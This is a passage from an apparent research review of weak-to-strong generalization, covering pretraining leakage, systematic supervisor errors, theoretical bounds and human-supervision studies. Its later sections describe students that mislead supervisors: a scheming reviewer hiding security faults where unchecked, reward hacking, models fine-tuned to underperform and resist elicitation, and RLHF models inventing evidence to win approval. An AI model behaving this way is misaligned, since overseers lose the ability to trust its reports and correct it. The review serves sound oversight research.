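Le and colleagues also tested each student on datasets it had not trained on. With plain training, students fell an average of 1.0 point short of the strong ceiling on their own dataset and 6.4 points short on the others. Students trained on correct labels showed most of the same shortfall on the other datasets, and weak supervision accounted for only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points. The rest came from differences between the datasets' preferences, which are a problem for any reward model that has to judge something new.

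The phrase "weak-to-strong generalization" now also covers work with a different purpose. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid the cost of running reinforcement learning on a large model, so they ran it on a small one and transferred the resulting changes to the large one. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 56.7% to 63.1%, although the small teacher scored only 51.3%. The small model had trained on answers that a computer could check, so the result provides little evidence about supervisors who make mistakes.

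### Pretraining leakage

All these students were pretrained on text that contained many examples of people doing the tasks well, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. A superhuman system might not have such examples for its tasks. One of the language datasets consists of simple science questions, and Burns and colleagues think GPT-4's training text very likely contained similar questions, with answers, in some form. The text also included many chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher, the level of a strong club player. These players didn't always choose the best move, but they played competently.

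Drawing out the skill with weak labels may therefore have been easy, because it was already a familiar human skill. For the largest models, five correct examples in a prompt often worked about as well as fine-tuning on a full set of correct labels. A system that is better than any person at designing experiments can't have learned that skill from text written by people who were worse at it. It would have to develop the skill some other way, perhaps through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues suspect that such a skill would be harder to draw out, in which case their results are too optimistic.

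Burns and colleagues offered a partial reply using images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were models trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, so they had never been given the answers to this or any other classification task. Burns and colleagues left the DINO models unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of each, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs. They tested these classifiers on 10,000 more.

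| Student | Supervisor | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

So a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen labelled examples beforehand. That rules out the simplest version of the worry, in which weak-to-strong generalization is just the recall of answers from the training data. It doesn't address the harder version, which is whether weak supervision can draw out a distinction that people can't make. The photographs show things like dogs and furniture, which people sort into categories because they look different, so a method that groups pictures by appearance will produce roughly the same categories. The better of the two students also recovered a smaller share of its performance gap, though two students are too few to show a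 trend.

### How much of the work pretraining does

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues used 1-billion-parameter models to supervise larger models from the same families at different stages of pretraining. The students were 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The tasks were to judge which reply was more helpful or more harmless.

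In roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots, the student was no more accurate than its supervisor. Its accuracy then rose above the supervisor's before levelling off and fluctuating. The student's advantage also correlated closely with how easily a simple linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the student's internal activations. On one dataset, this measure explained about 90% of the variation between Pythia snapshots, and it was a better predictor of the advantage than how well the model predicted text.

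This is good evidence that pretraining matters, but weaker evidence about leakage. An early snapshot is bad at almost everything, so it may have failed only because it was not yet a strong student. The correlation is also partly built in, because the students in this study were linear classifiers on top of an unchanged model. A direct test of leakage would remove the human answers from the pretraining text while keeping the model just as capable. Comparing snapshots can't separate the effect of seeing those answers from the effect of being more capable.

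Yao and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical model in which pretraining gives the student a rough idea of the right direction before it sees any labels. A student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. One that starts close enough moves towards the truth, but the bound on its remaining squared error includes a term that more training doesn't remove:

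2φ² ÷ μ²

Here φ limits how far the supervisor's systematic errors can push training off course, and μ is how strongly the task pulls the student back. Doubling the supervisor's bias quadruples this term. As the task gets harder, the region from which the student can succeed shrinks, so pretraining has to land closer to the right answer and the supervisor has to be less biased. This result is discouraging for superhuman research, where the tasks are hard, the relevant text may not exist, and the supervisors are unreliable. However, the model is very simple, and Yao and colleagues point out that other theoretical work has found conditions under which a student can beat its supervisor without pretraining. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reached a more hopeful result for small two-layer networks. They proved that weak labels can bring out a skill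 acquired in pretraining without destroying the model's other skills.

A second 2026 study, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues), comes closer to testing leakage, although it has no weak model. Izmailov, a lead researcher on the 2023 OpenAI paper, also worked on this one. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. They made the supervision worse in three ways. Some models got only eight problems. Others got a partly wrong answer key, in which the false answers were the model's own most common mistakes. The rest got no key, and training rewarded answers that agreed with the model's other attempts or that the model was confident in.

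They compared Qwen models, some of which had trained on an extra trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical material, with Llama models, which had trained on much less mathematics. Trained on eight mathematics problems, two small Qwen models gained about 30 points on a standard test before their training scores levelled off, while a Llama model twice their size gained 11. On mathematics and science, Qwen kept its gains with up to 70% of the answer key wrong, but Llama got worse once half of it was wrong.

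At 50%, Qwen also got worse on puzzles about graphs and grids, which rarely appear in pretraining text. This is the study's most informative comparison, because the same family of models could cope with bad supervision on familiar subjects but not on an unfamiliar one. When there was no answer key, rewarding agreement helped only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics, and rewarding confidence eventually made every model worse.

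A supervisor who could see only the training scores would have picked the wrong model. Llama reached a perfect score on its eight problems much sooner than Qwen did, but largely by memorising the answers, and the reasoning it wrote out often didn't support them.

Rahman and colleagues then got a small Llama model to learn under all three kinds of poor supervision by first training it on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text, followed by 43,500 problems with fully written-out reasoning. The extra text was not enough when the solutions left out the reasoning. Training on the reasoning without the extra text brought smaller gains and failed with the noisy key. This shows that a model's preparation can matter more than the quality of the final supervision. But the preparation consisted of good mathematical writing and solutions whose answers someone had already confirmed, and there would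 be very little of either for research beyond human ability.

### Skills that people don't have

A more encouraging result comes from a task at which models are already much better than people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no human labels and instead searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The task was to identify which of two blog posts was written by a man. Human annotators got about 60% right. The method got 80% right, which was as good as training on correct answers and better than giving the model the human labels in a prompt.

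So researchers have drawn out at least one skill that human judges lack, without using the answers. But this result does not rule out leakage. Many bloggers mention their sex, so the pretraining text could have directly supplied the connection between style and sex, even though people are bad at noticing it. To test a case where their method should fail, the same researchers invented a standard for good poems that depended on the sun, which has nothing to do with how a model ordinarily represents a poem's quality. The method did no better than guessing.

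Another way to avoid unreliable labels is to train only on cases that people can judge correctly, and hope that the student extends what it learns to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess, using correct answers to easy puzzles. The students improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as the same model with no puzzle training, or slightly worse. A human supervisor's reliable labels would also come mostly from easy cases, such as obvious bugs and simple experiments, while people would want a superhuman researcher for the hard ones.

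Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both learning from easy cases and learning without labels on datasets designed to be harder. They argue that the usual datasets make these methods look better than they are, because nothing in them stands out to the model more than whether a statement is true. In one test, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Performance also fell when the training examples were almost all of one kind, as they would be in a search for rare malicious code.

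In their last test, Canavan and colleagues looked at questions that a model can't settle, such as fuzzy conceptual research questions. They used political value judgements as a stand-in and mixed them with ordinary mathematics problems. A good method would give confident answers to the mathematics and uncertain ones to the politics. None of the methods they tried did this reliably, so a supervisor could not use the model's confidence to tell which answers to trust.

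## Are a small model's mistakes like a human supervisor's?

A small model can stand in for a human supervisor only if it makes the kind of mistakes a person would make. PGR reflects how often the supervisor is wrong, but the same student can learn very different things from two supervisors with the same error rate.

Suppose a supervisor picks the better of two answers to each of 1,000 questions. The longer answer is better for 700 questions and the shorter one for 300. A careless supervisor can tell which answer is better but marks the wrong one 300 times, at random. A length-biased supervisor always marks the longer answer, and so is also wrong 300 times. The student might learn from these labels to pick the better answer or to pick the longer one.

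| Rule | Matches the careless supervisor | Matches the length-biased supervisor | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 700 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Choose the longer answer | 580 | 1,000 | 700 |

The careless supervisor marked the longer answer as better on 580 questions, correctly on 490 and by mistake on 90.

Training favours the rule that matches more labels. The careless supervisor's student would learn to choose the better answer, because no simple rule predicts random slips. The length-biased supervisor's student would learn to choose the longer answer, and would be wrong as often as its supervisor. With a strong ceiling of 100%, the PGR would be 1 for the careless supervisor and 0 for the length-biased one.

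Repeating the labelling helps only with the careless supervisor. If that supervisor labelled everything nine times, making independent mistakes each time, a majority vote would cut the errors from 300 to about 99. The length-biased supervisor would give the same 300 wrong answers every time, which is what makes its errors systematic. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, cites evidence that real AI judges favour wordy answers and that human annotators sometimes share such biases.

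EleutherAI suggests thinking of pretraining as a prior, a starting preference for some rules over others. Even if the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule of thumb than for the truth, the student starts out favouring the truth. How long that protects the student depends on the errors. An idealised learner might begin with odds of a million to one in favour of "choose the better answer" and assume that nine labels in ten follow whichever rule is right. Each question on which the length-biased supervisor marks a worse, longer answer as better shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards the length rule. Seven such questions are enough to overturn the initial preference, and they would turn up within about 23 labels. Real networks learn far less efficiently, but the same thing can happen to them more slowly.

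### A student that can predict its supervisor

Burns and colleagues call their version of this problem imitation saliency. A concept is salient to a model if the model already represents it clearly enough for a little training to bring it out. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they will have learned from so much human writing. When such a model trains on human labels, "what a human rater would say" may be at least as easy to learn as "what is true", and it fits the labels better. The model would then reproduce people's answers, including their mistakes, even if it could do much better.

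The student models in the 2023 experiments had been trained to predict human text, but not the output of a small GPT-4-family model. Copying their supervisor may therefore have been harder for them than copying a person would be for a future model, which would make the results too optimistic.

A forum post from November 2025, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, adds that this protection depends on the pretraining text. If that text included a great deal of the supervisor's output, the student could easily learn to mimic the supervisor. The post also compares copying a supervisor to faithfully emulating an old game console, which takes a much more powerful computer. A student that is only somewhat stronger than its supervisor may therefore fail to copy it exactly, but a larger gap could eventually make copying easier.

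The students in the 2023 experiments did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes, which is why their accuracy often fell later in training. The fall began well before they had finished one pass through the training data. Ordinary overfitting comes from memorising repeated examples, but these students were still seeing each example for the first time, so they must have been learning a pattern in the errors. On the preference task, stopping training at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR.

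The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor gets 70 out of 100 questions right and the student gives the same answer on 80, the student must have repeated at least 10 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. The confidence term reduced this agreement, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few of its best results, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it was trained on.

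Larger students, however, copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever it trains on. The result also seems to conflict with their finding that accuracy fell during training mainly when the gap between student and supervisor was large. The explanation may be that a large student is much more accurate than its supervisor early in training, so copying even a few errors can lower its accuracy more than it would a smaller student's.

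Burns and colleagues conclude that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. This is encouraging for using small models as supervisors. But it is also a reason to doubt that the trend would hold under human supervision, since a larger model would presumably be better at predicting people.

### Changing the errors and keeping the accuracy

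Burns and colleagues directly tested how much the type of error matters by constructing artificial supervisors. They trained simple linear classifiers on one model's internal representation of a set of science questions. Each weak supervisor could use only some of the representation's features, while the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. The student did little better than its supervisors, whose accuracy ranged from about 58% to 85%.

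They then replaced those labels with correct ones and flipped enough at random to give the same accuracies. This time the student did substantially better than its labels. They also combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

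They ran a similar test with fully fine-tuned language models. They started with correct labels and made as many of them wrong as the usual small supervisor would have. In one version they changed labels at random, in another they changed those on the longest questions, and in a third they changed those on the questions the strong ceiling model had answered correctly with the most confidence. PGR varied greatly between versions. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With errors on the longest questions, students learned the pattern much faster than they learned the small model's usual mistakes.

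In their harshest test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the weak supervisor's answer to every question and asking the student for its own. Average PGR on the language tasks dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training. With the confidence term, it dropped from around 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed real gains.

This test exaggerates the problem, because a human rater's opinion won't usually be written into the question. A future model would have to work out what the rater would say, and how much easier that is than working out the truth will vary by task. But the result shows how much the headline figures depend on the students finding it hard to copy their supervisors, and that the confidence term mostly stops working when copying is easy.

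Later work has found the same weakness on mathematics. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that strong models readily fit a weak supervisor's wrong answers, and that just filtering out those answers lowers the quality of the remaining questions, so the student generalizes poorly to hard questions. Improving both the labels and the questions raised PGR, to as much as 100% for some models.

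### Gaining from what the student can't copy

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result that puts this pattern into a formula. They call the error that remains between the trained student's answers and its supervisor's labels the misfit. Under their assumptions:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The supervisor's error, the student's error and the misfit are all average squared differences. The misfit measures how far the student's answers remain from its supervisor's after training. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, so if the supervisor's error is 9 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 5.

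The proof is geometric. It treats the functions the student could learn as a region with no dents, and the supervisor as a point outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. If the truth lies inside the region, the angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the squared distance from student to supervisor plus the squared distance from student to truth.

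This requires several assumptions:

- The task is to predict a number, with squared error as the measure.
- Any weighted average of two functions the student could learn is also one it could learn. This holds if training changes only the last linear layer of a network, but generally not if it changes the whole network.
- The student could represent the truth exactly.
- Training finds the best possible fit to unlimited labels.

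Charikar and colleagues also proved a version that drops the last two assumptions but adds error terms. These terms shrink as the student gets closer to being able to represent the truth and as the number of labels grows. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the actual gain was close to the misfit. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extended the result to a loss that compares probability distributions, and warned that too much optimization makes the student rely too heavily on weak labels.

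If the student can represent its supervisor perfectly, then with unlimited labels the misfit falls to zero and the student becomes a copy of the supervisor, so it gains nothing. The forum post compares weak-to-strong generalization to learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos and so learns roughly what the author meant, but a reader who could also predict the typist's habits would learn the typos too. By this reasoning, the better a model can predict human raters, the less useful plain training on their labels would be.

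The misfit is a less reliable guide when the student can't represent the truth. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analysed students that keep the part of a supervisor's answer they can represent and discard the rest. For these students:

gain = the supervisor's error that the student can't represent − the student's own unavoidable error

The unavoidable error is what would remain after training on perfect labels. In one of the paper's examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisor's error. With an error of 6, the student does worse than its supervisor.

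Li and Cai also constructed two worlds in which the supervisor gives identical labels and the student learns identical answers. In one, training raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25, while in the other it lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. The misfit is 1 in both. Nobody could tell the two worlds apart without some correct answers, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Li and Cai also show that a modest number of correct labels can be enough to choose between supervisors, but even that many may be hard to get for research that people can't judge reliably.

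### When copying is possible but doesn't happen

A student that can copy its supervisor won't necessarily do so. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) studied a simplified case in which the supervisor's accuracy is close to random guessing, and the student can represent the supervisor fully and fits every training label exactly. They proved that, under certain conditions, the student's accuracy on new examples still rises from chance to nearly perfect as the number of the supervisor's labels grows.

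This works because the student has many more features than labels, so many rules fit the labels, and training picks the one with the smallest weights. The features that matter for the true task are prominent in the student's representation, so that rule can use them while spreading the supervisor's errors thinly over thousands of other features. Charikar and colleagues' result describes what happens when the student has enough labels to determine the supervisor's labeling rule, which Wu and Sahai's students never have.

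In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) worked out how the number of labels affects the student's performance when supervisor and student are the same kind of linear model, trained in the same way until they fit their data exactly. The student has no advantage in size or method, but it can still beat its supervisor if it gets an intermediate number of labels. It learns too little about the task from fewer labels, and more labels give it enough information to reproduce the supervisor's errors.

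They also analysed students with more features than their supervisors. Either the number of labels or the number of features can then limit copying. Whichever is scarcer is the "active bottleneck", which determines how much of the supervisor's error the student copies. If labels are scarce, the student gains only within a certain range, and adding labels eventually removes the gain. If features are scarce, adding labels helps, but the student needs more than a minimum number of features to gain at all. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, which also found that adding labels from a teacher eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

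This suggests that having few human labels could help, since the student would be less able to learn its raters' habits. I would be cautious about relying on this, because the theory assumes that the student has to learn those habits from the labels. A model that had already learned them from human writing might copy them after training on only a few labels. The theory also assumes that the supervisor's errors come from noisy, limited data, which is quite different from a shared human bias.

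### Labels from people in a hurry

The most direct way to test whether small models are good stand-ins for human supervisors is to have people supervise instead. Burns and colleagues suggested checking whether eight- or nine-year-olds supervising the strongest models would give similar results. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) did something close to this with adults by giving them too little time.

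Assistants usually learn from example answers first and from RLHF afterwards. For the RLHF stage, Ye and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method. They compared DPO with their own method, which uses the supervisor's comparisons to repair the example answers. If the supervisor prefers a model's new answer to an original example, the new answer replaces it, and a fresh model is trained on the improved set.

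Small models supplied both the examples and the comparisons in most of the experiments, which covered mathematics, database code and safe instruction-following. The larger models outperformed the examples they had learned from. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then improved their performance little or not at all, while repairing the examples continued to improve it.

In the human version, online workers wrote answers to 1,000 everyday instructions, spending one or two minutes on each. Comparing answers took them 30 seconds to a minute. The student was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. One worker, asked to explain the machine-learning method called a random forest, described an unmapped natural forest. A worker comparing that answer with the model's chose the model's correct explanation.

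Repairing the examples again worked better than DPO, but this time DPO did improve the model. Under some settings the model improved quickly and then levelled off, and under others it improved slowly. The results most resembled the simulations with unreliable examples but reliable comparisons. People in a hurry wrote poor answers but could still recognise better ones, so a small model that was bad at both was too pessimistic a substitute for them.

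This is useful evidence that small models can understate what human supervisors can do, but it comes from easy tasks. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure may not produce the same errors as a lack of ability. Someone who misreads a question in a hurry would often correct the mistake with another minute, whereas someone who doesn't understand an experiment might not. The study also didn't match the workers and the small models for accuracy, so it can't separate the effect of the kind of errors from that of their number. A cleaner test would train identical students on human labels and small-model labels for the same questions, with the two sets chosen to be equally accurate.

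Another approach is to make the artificial supervisor more human. *Can we trust the judge?*, a forum proposal, suggests building known cognitive biases into debate experiments and modelling human judgement with signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge can tell right from wrong from how readily the judge says "right". Two judges with the same accuracy can differ in both respects. A student could learn a judge's excessive readiness to approve as easily as a judge's preference for long answers.

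### Mistakes that models share

Small supervisors and their students may also make the same mistakes independently, without any copying. Goel and colleagues measured this with a score that corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity score is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full score also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

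Across 12 pairs of models and 15 of the original language tasks, the correlation between this similarity, measured before training, and the student's gain was −0.85. Differences in accuracy between supervisor and student accounted for much of this correlation. After controlling for them, it was −0.35, still clearly different from zero.

The students also learned something new from their supervisors. The trained students were right on 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the strong ceiling model got right, so they were drawing on their own knowledge. They were also right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge from the supervisor. A student that combined all the knowledge in both models would average about 89%, compared with 86% for the ceiling model, so the strong ceiling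 is not a true upper limit.

Human supervisors could have an advantage here if they know things that models don't, although Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. A student might still learn to imitate a human mistake that it would never make by itself, if the mistake is easy to predict. Small models, by contrast, make some of the same mistakes as the student, but their other mistakes are hard for it to copy.

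Human supervisors who use AI help are also exposed to errors that AI systems share. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. If a person asks several AI systems to check an experiment, they may all approve it because they miss the same error. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be a bigger problem in automated research than among human researchers, because AI systems share weights, data and training.

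### Are the results too hopeful or too gloomy?

Weak-to-strong experiments probably overstate how well plain training on a human supervisor's labels would work. In all of Burns and colleagues' tests, students gained less when the supervisor's errors were easier to copy, and a model that understands people well would find human errors easier to copy than a small model's. Some newer methods also use information that a person can't supply, such as the small supervisor's internal activations in *Trust Functions*.

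But a small model in these experiments labels each example once and never reconsiders. A person can notice a bias, ask a colleague, run some code or rewrite the instructions. The length-biased supervisor from the earlier example might discover the problem after looking at a few disagreements with the student, and then ask for answers of equal length, which would remove an error that relabelling could not.

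How much these advantages help depends on whether the people involved can see the error. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study could search the internet and still did no better than the model. Researchers with the same training may share a mistaken assumption, in which case consulting each other mainly makes them more confident. Tools help most with the well-defined parts of research.

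A low error rate on ordinary questions may not make people reliable supervisors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a debate in which people answer only the small questions on which the larger argument depends. If people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, training the debaters to win could lead them to raise strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%, so people would be wrong almost every time.

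The post proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule a small fraction of the human answers, so that the claim succeeds only if its supporting argument survives that many errors. A commenter asked how anyone could measure the fraction without knowing the right answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise could check some of the answers, and that researchers might otherwise have to set the fraction as high as they could without preventing useful work. The commenter also objected that an attacker might need to overrule only a tiny fraction of all possible answers to defeat a true claim, if those were the only relevant ones.

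## Would the results hold if the stronger model tried to mislead its supervisor?

In the AI Security Institute's debate example, training pushes a model towards the questions that people get wrong. The standard weak-to-strong experiment gives the stronger model no such incentive, so the model's mistakes come from errors in its labels and from its own limits. A superhuman model might also mislead its supervisor on purpose, or because training had rewarded misleading answers.

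A stronger student can go wrong in at least four ways. Suppose a model reviews programs for security faults and knows more about security than its supervisor.

- A passive student fits whatever labels it gets. If the supervisor always overlooks one kind of fault, the student may learn to overlook it too.
- A persuasive student has learned from human approval. Raters tend to approve reviews that sound thorough, so training reinforces thorough-sounding reviews, including wrong ones.
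- A score-gaming student has learned to raise its measured score without doing the job, which is reward hacking. If the score counts reported faults, it may report faults that don't exist.
- A scheming student recognises a fault and keeps quiet about it because the fault serves a hidden objective. It reviews honestly wherever it expects someone to check.

Only the scheming student needs a plan. Training can produce the persuasive and score-gaming students just by reinforcing whatever earned approval or points.

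In the standard weak-to-strong design, the supervisor labels every example before the student's training begins and never sees the student's answers, so the student can't influence the labels by being persuasive. Most answers are also just a choice between two options, so the student can't argue for them. Burns and colleagues studied students that copy the supervisor's mistakes, which is different from knowing the right answer and withholding it. A student could in principle bring a hidden objective from earlier training, but the design neither creates one nor tests for it. In debate experiments, a model does argue for a false answer, but only because the experimenters assigned it that side.

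### What a strategic student would change

Suppose a supervisor can check 800 of the 1,000 answers a student gives. A passive student and a strategic student each make 50 errors. The passive student makes errors at the same rate across all 1,000 answers, while the strategic student makes them only in the 200 that the supervisor can't check.

| | Errors in the 800 checked answers | Errors in the 200 unchecked answers | Error rate the supervisor would expect in the 200 | Actual error rate in the 200 |
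|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive student | 40 | 10 | 5% | 5% |
| Strategic student | 0 | 50 | 0% | 25% |

Both students are right 95% of the time, so an experimenter with the full answer key would calculate the same PGR for each. The supervisor has no key for the last 200 answers, so it would prefer the strategic student. A real passive student would probably also do worse on the unchecked questions, because they tend to be harder, but the supervisor would usually be warned by some errors among the checked answers.

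Undetected errors can accumulate even when a model isn't trying to mislead its supervisor, because training against the errors that reviewers notice leaves the ones they miss. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects this optimisation pressure to concentrate automated researchers' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

A strategic student also makes tests less informative. If a passive student scores 95% on held-out questions, it will probably score about 95% on similar questions later. That inference fails if the student can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each. *Ten levels of AI alignment difficulty*, a forum post, argues that a model which deceives only to earn reward during training should reveal its deception when overseers put it in new situations. A model with a long-term hidden aim could keep deceiving them in those situations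 too, so scalable oversight alone would not catch it.

PGR would become harder to interpret, because the copy of the model that sets the strong ceiling might hold back too. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the model could reach 95%. If the copy trained on correct labels holds back and scores 77%, the PGR is 15 ÷ 17, or 0.88. Measured against the model's real ability, it would be 15 ÷ 35, or 0.43. The higher figure would show that the two copies performed similarly, not that supervision had drawn out the model's full ability. Some models can be trained to hold back. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned to underperform selectively resisted reinforcement learning meant to draw out their abilities.

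### Conflicting goals and the deception score

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, tested whether weak-to-strong students go wrong in the areas their supervisors know least about. The models had to pick the more harmless of two replies to a prompt. A small model trained on 4,000 correctly labelled examples, then labelled another 4,000 for a larger model to train on. A further 4,000 examples formed the test set. The first experiments used GPT-2 and OPT models, and later ones added Mistral and Llama models.

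Yang and colleagues then added a training incentive for the student to become less harmless. In the explicit version, whenever the student favoured the harmful reply during training, the objective rewarded it for favouring that reply more strongly. In the implicit version, which is more realistic, they also trained the student on 4,000 examples of helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness. For comparison, they trained another student on the weak harmlessness labels alone.

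Some answers were right in the comparison student and wrong in the student with conflicting goals. Yang and colleagues call these the conflict tax, and they sorted them by what each model knew. They counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right reply at least 75% confidence. This gives a deception score:

deception score = new errors on questions the student knows and the supervisor doesn't ÷ all new errors

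If the conflict causes 100 new errors and 40 of them are on such questions, the score is 0.4.

When the models scored replies, deception scores were around 0.2 or higher in both versions. Some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 model as supervisor. Scores were higher when the student was more capable and when the supervisor was less capable. The same pattern appeared in preference optimization, where the student learned only which reply its supervisor preferred, not how confident the supervisor was. Keeping only labels that were both correct and confident did not lower the scores. Bootstrapping through a model of intermediate ability lowered them, but much of the problem remained.

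The score measures where errors fall, which is weaker evidence of deception than its name suggests. Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as deception, because they think a student should start failing on these questions last. But if such questions make up 30% of those the comparison student got right, new errors scattered at random would give a score of about 0.3. They partly address this by showing, for one supervisor, that the score grew faster than the share of such questions as students became more capable. They conclude that stronger students are probably more prone to deceive.

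A student with no idea what its supervisor knows could produce the same pattern. Where the supervisor doesn't know the answer, its labels are low-confidence or often wrong, so they push the student only weakly towards the harmless reply, and a competing objective would overturn those answers first. The explicit version makes this more likely, because its extra reward applies only where the student already leans towards the wrong answer, and bad labels would encourage that. The test with correct, confident labels doesn't rule out this explanation, because it gives the student no labels for the questions that are hard for its supervisor.

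Yang and colleagues also looked for deception when there was no conflict, by comparing students trained on weak labels with students trained on correct ones. They found a similar pattern but acknowledge that they could not fully separate active deception from the effect of wrong labels. Their main experiments control for this better because both students learned from the same weak labels, but wrong labels could still make an answer easier for the conflict to change.

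A follow-up measure is even further from measuring intent. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) define "blind-spot deception" as the share of a student's errors that it made confidently while its supervisor was close to undecided. A student that never knew the right answer would count as deceptive. Across eight combinations of training method and dataset, the measure ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%. It rose with the spread of the student's confidence (a rank correlation of 0.93), but some of that correlation follows from the definition, because a student whose confidence always stays near 50% can't be confidently wrong. Osooli and colleagues describe the correlations as exploratory.

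Errors that a supervisor can't see are dangerous whether or not the student model intends them, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better labels should help if the student isn't trying to mislead its supervisor, while a student that is trying to could move its errors elsewhere. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter could keep the labels fixed and change only what the student is told about which answers someone will check. If the errors moved to the answers it was told no one would check, that would be evidence that the student was making them strategically.

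### Students trained on human approval

The best-known evidence that ordinary training can produce a persuasive student comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024). People judged models' work from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a QuALITY story, and ten university students had ten minutes to judge each solution to a programming problem and could run their own tests. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it made people approve the models' work more often. The table shows how often people approved the model's answers to problems it got wrong both before and after RLHF.

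| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote. An automatic score had rewarded the programming models during training for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Gaming that score also taught them to produce work that misled people.

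A later attempt to reproduce the story result failed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could not check arguments against it. The researchers gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and made some other changes. After that, the student's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

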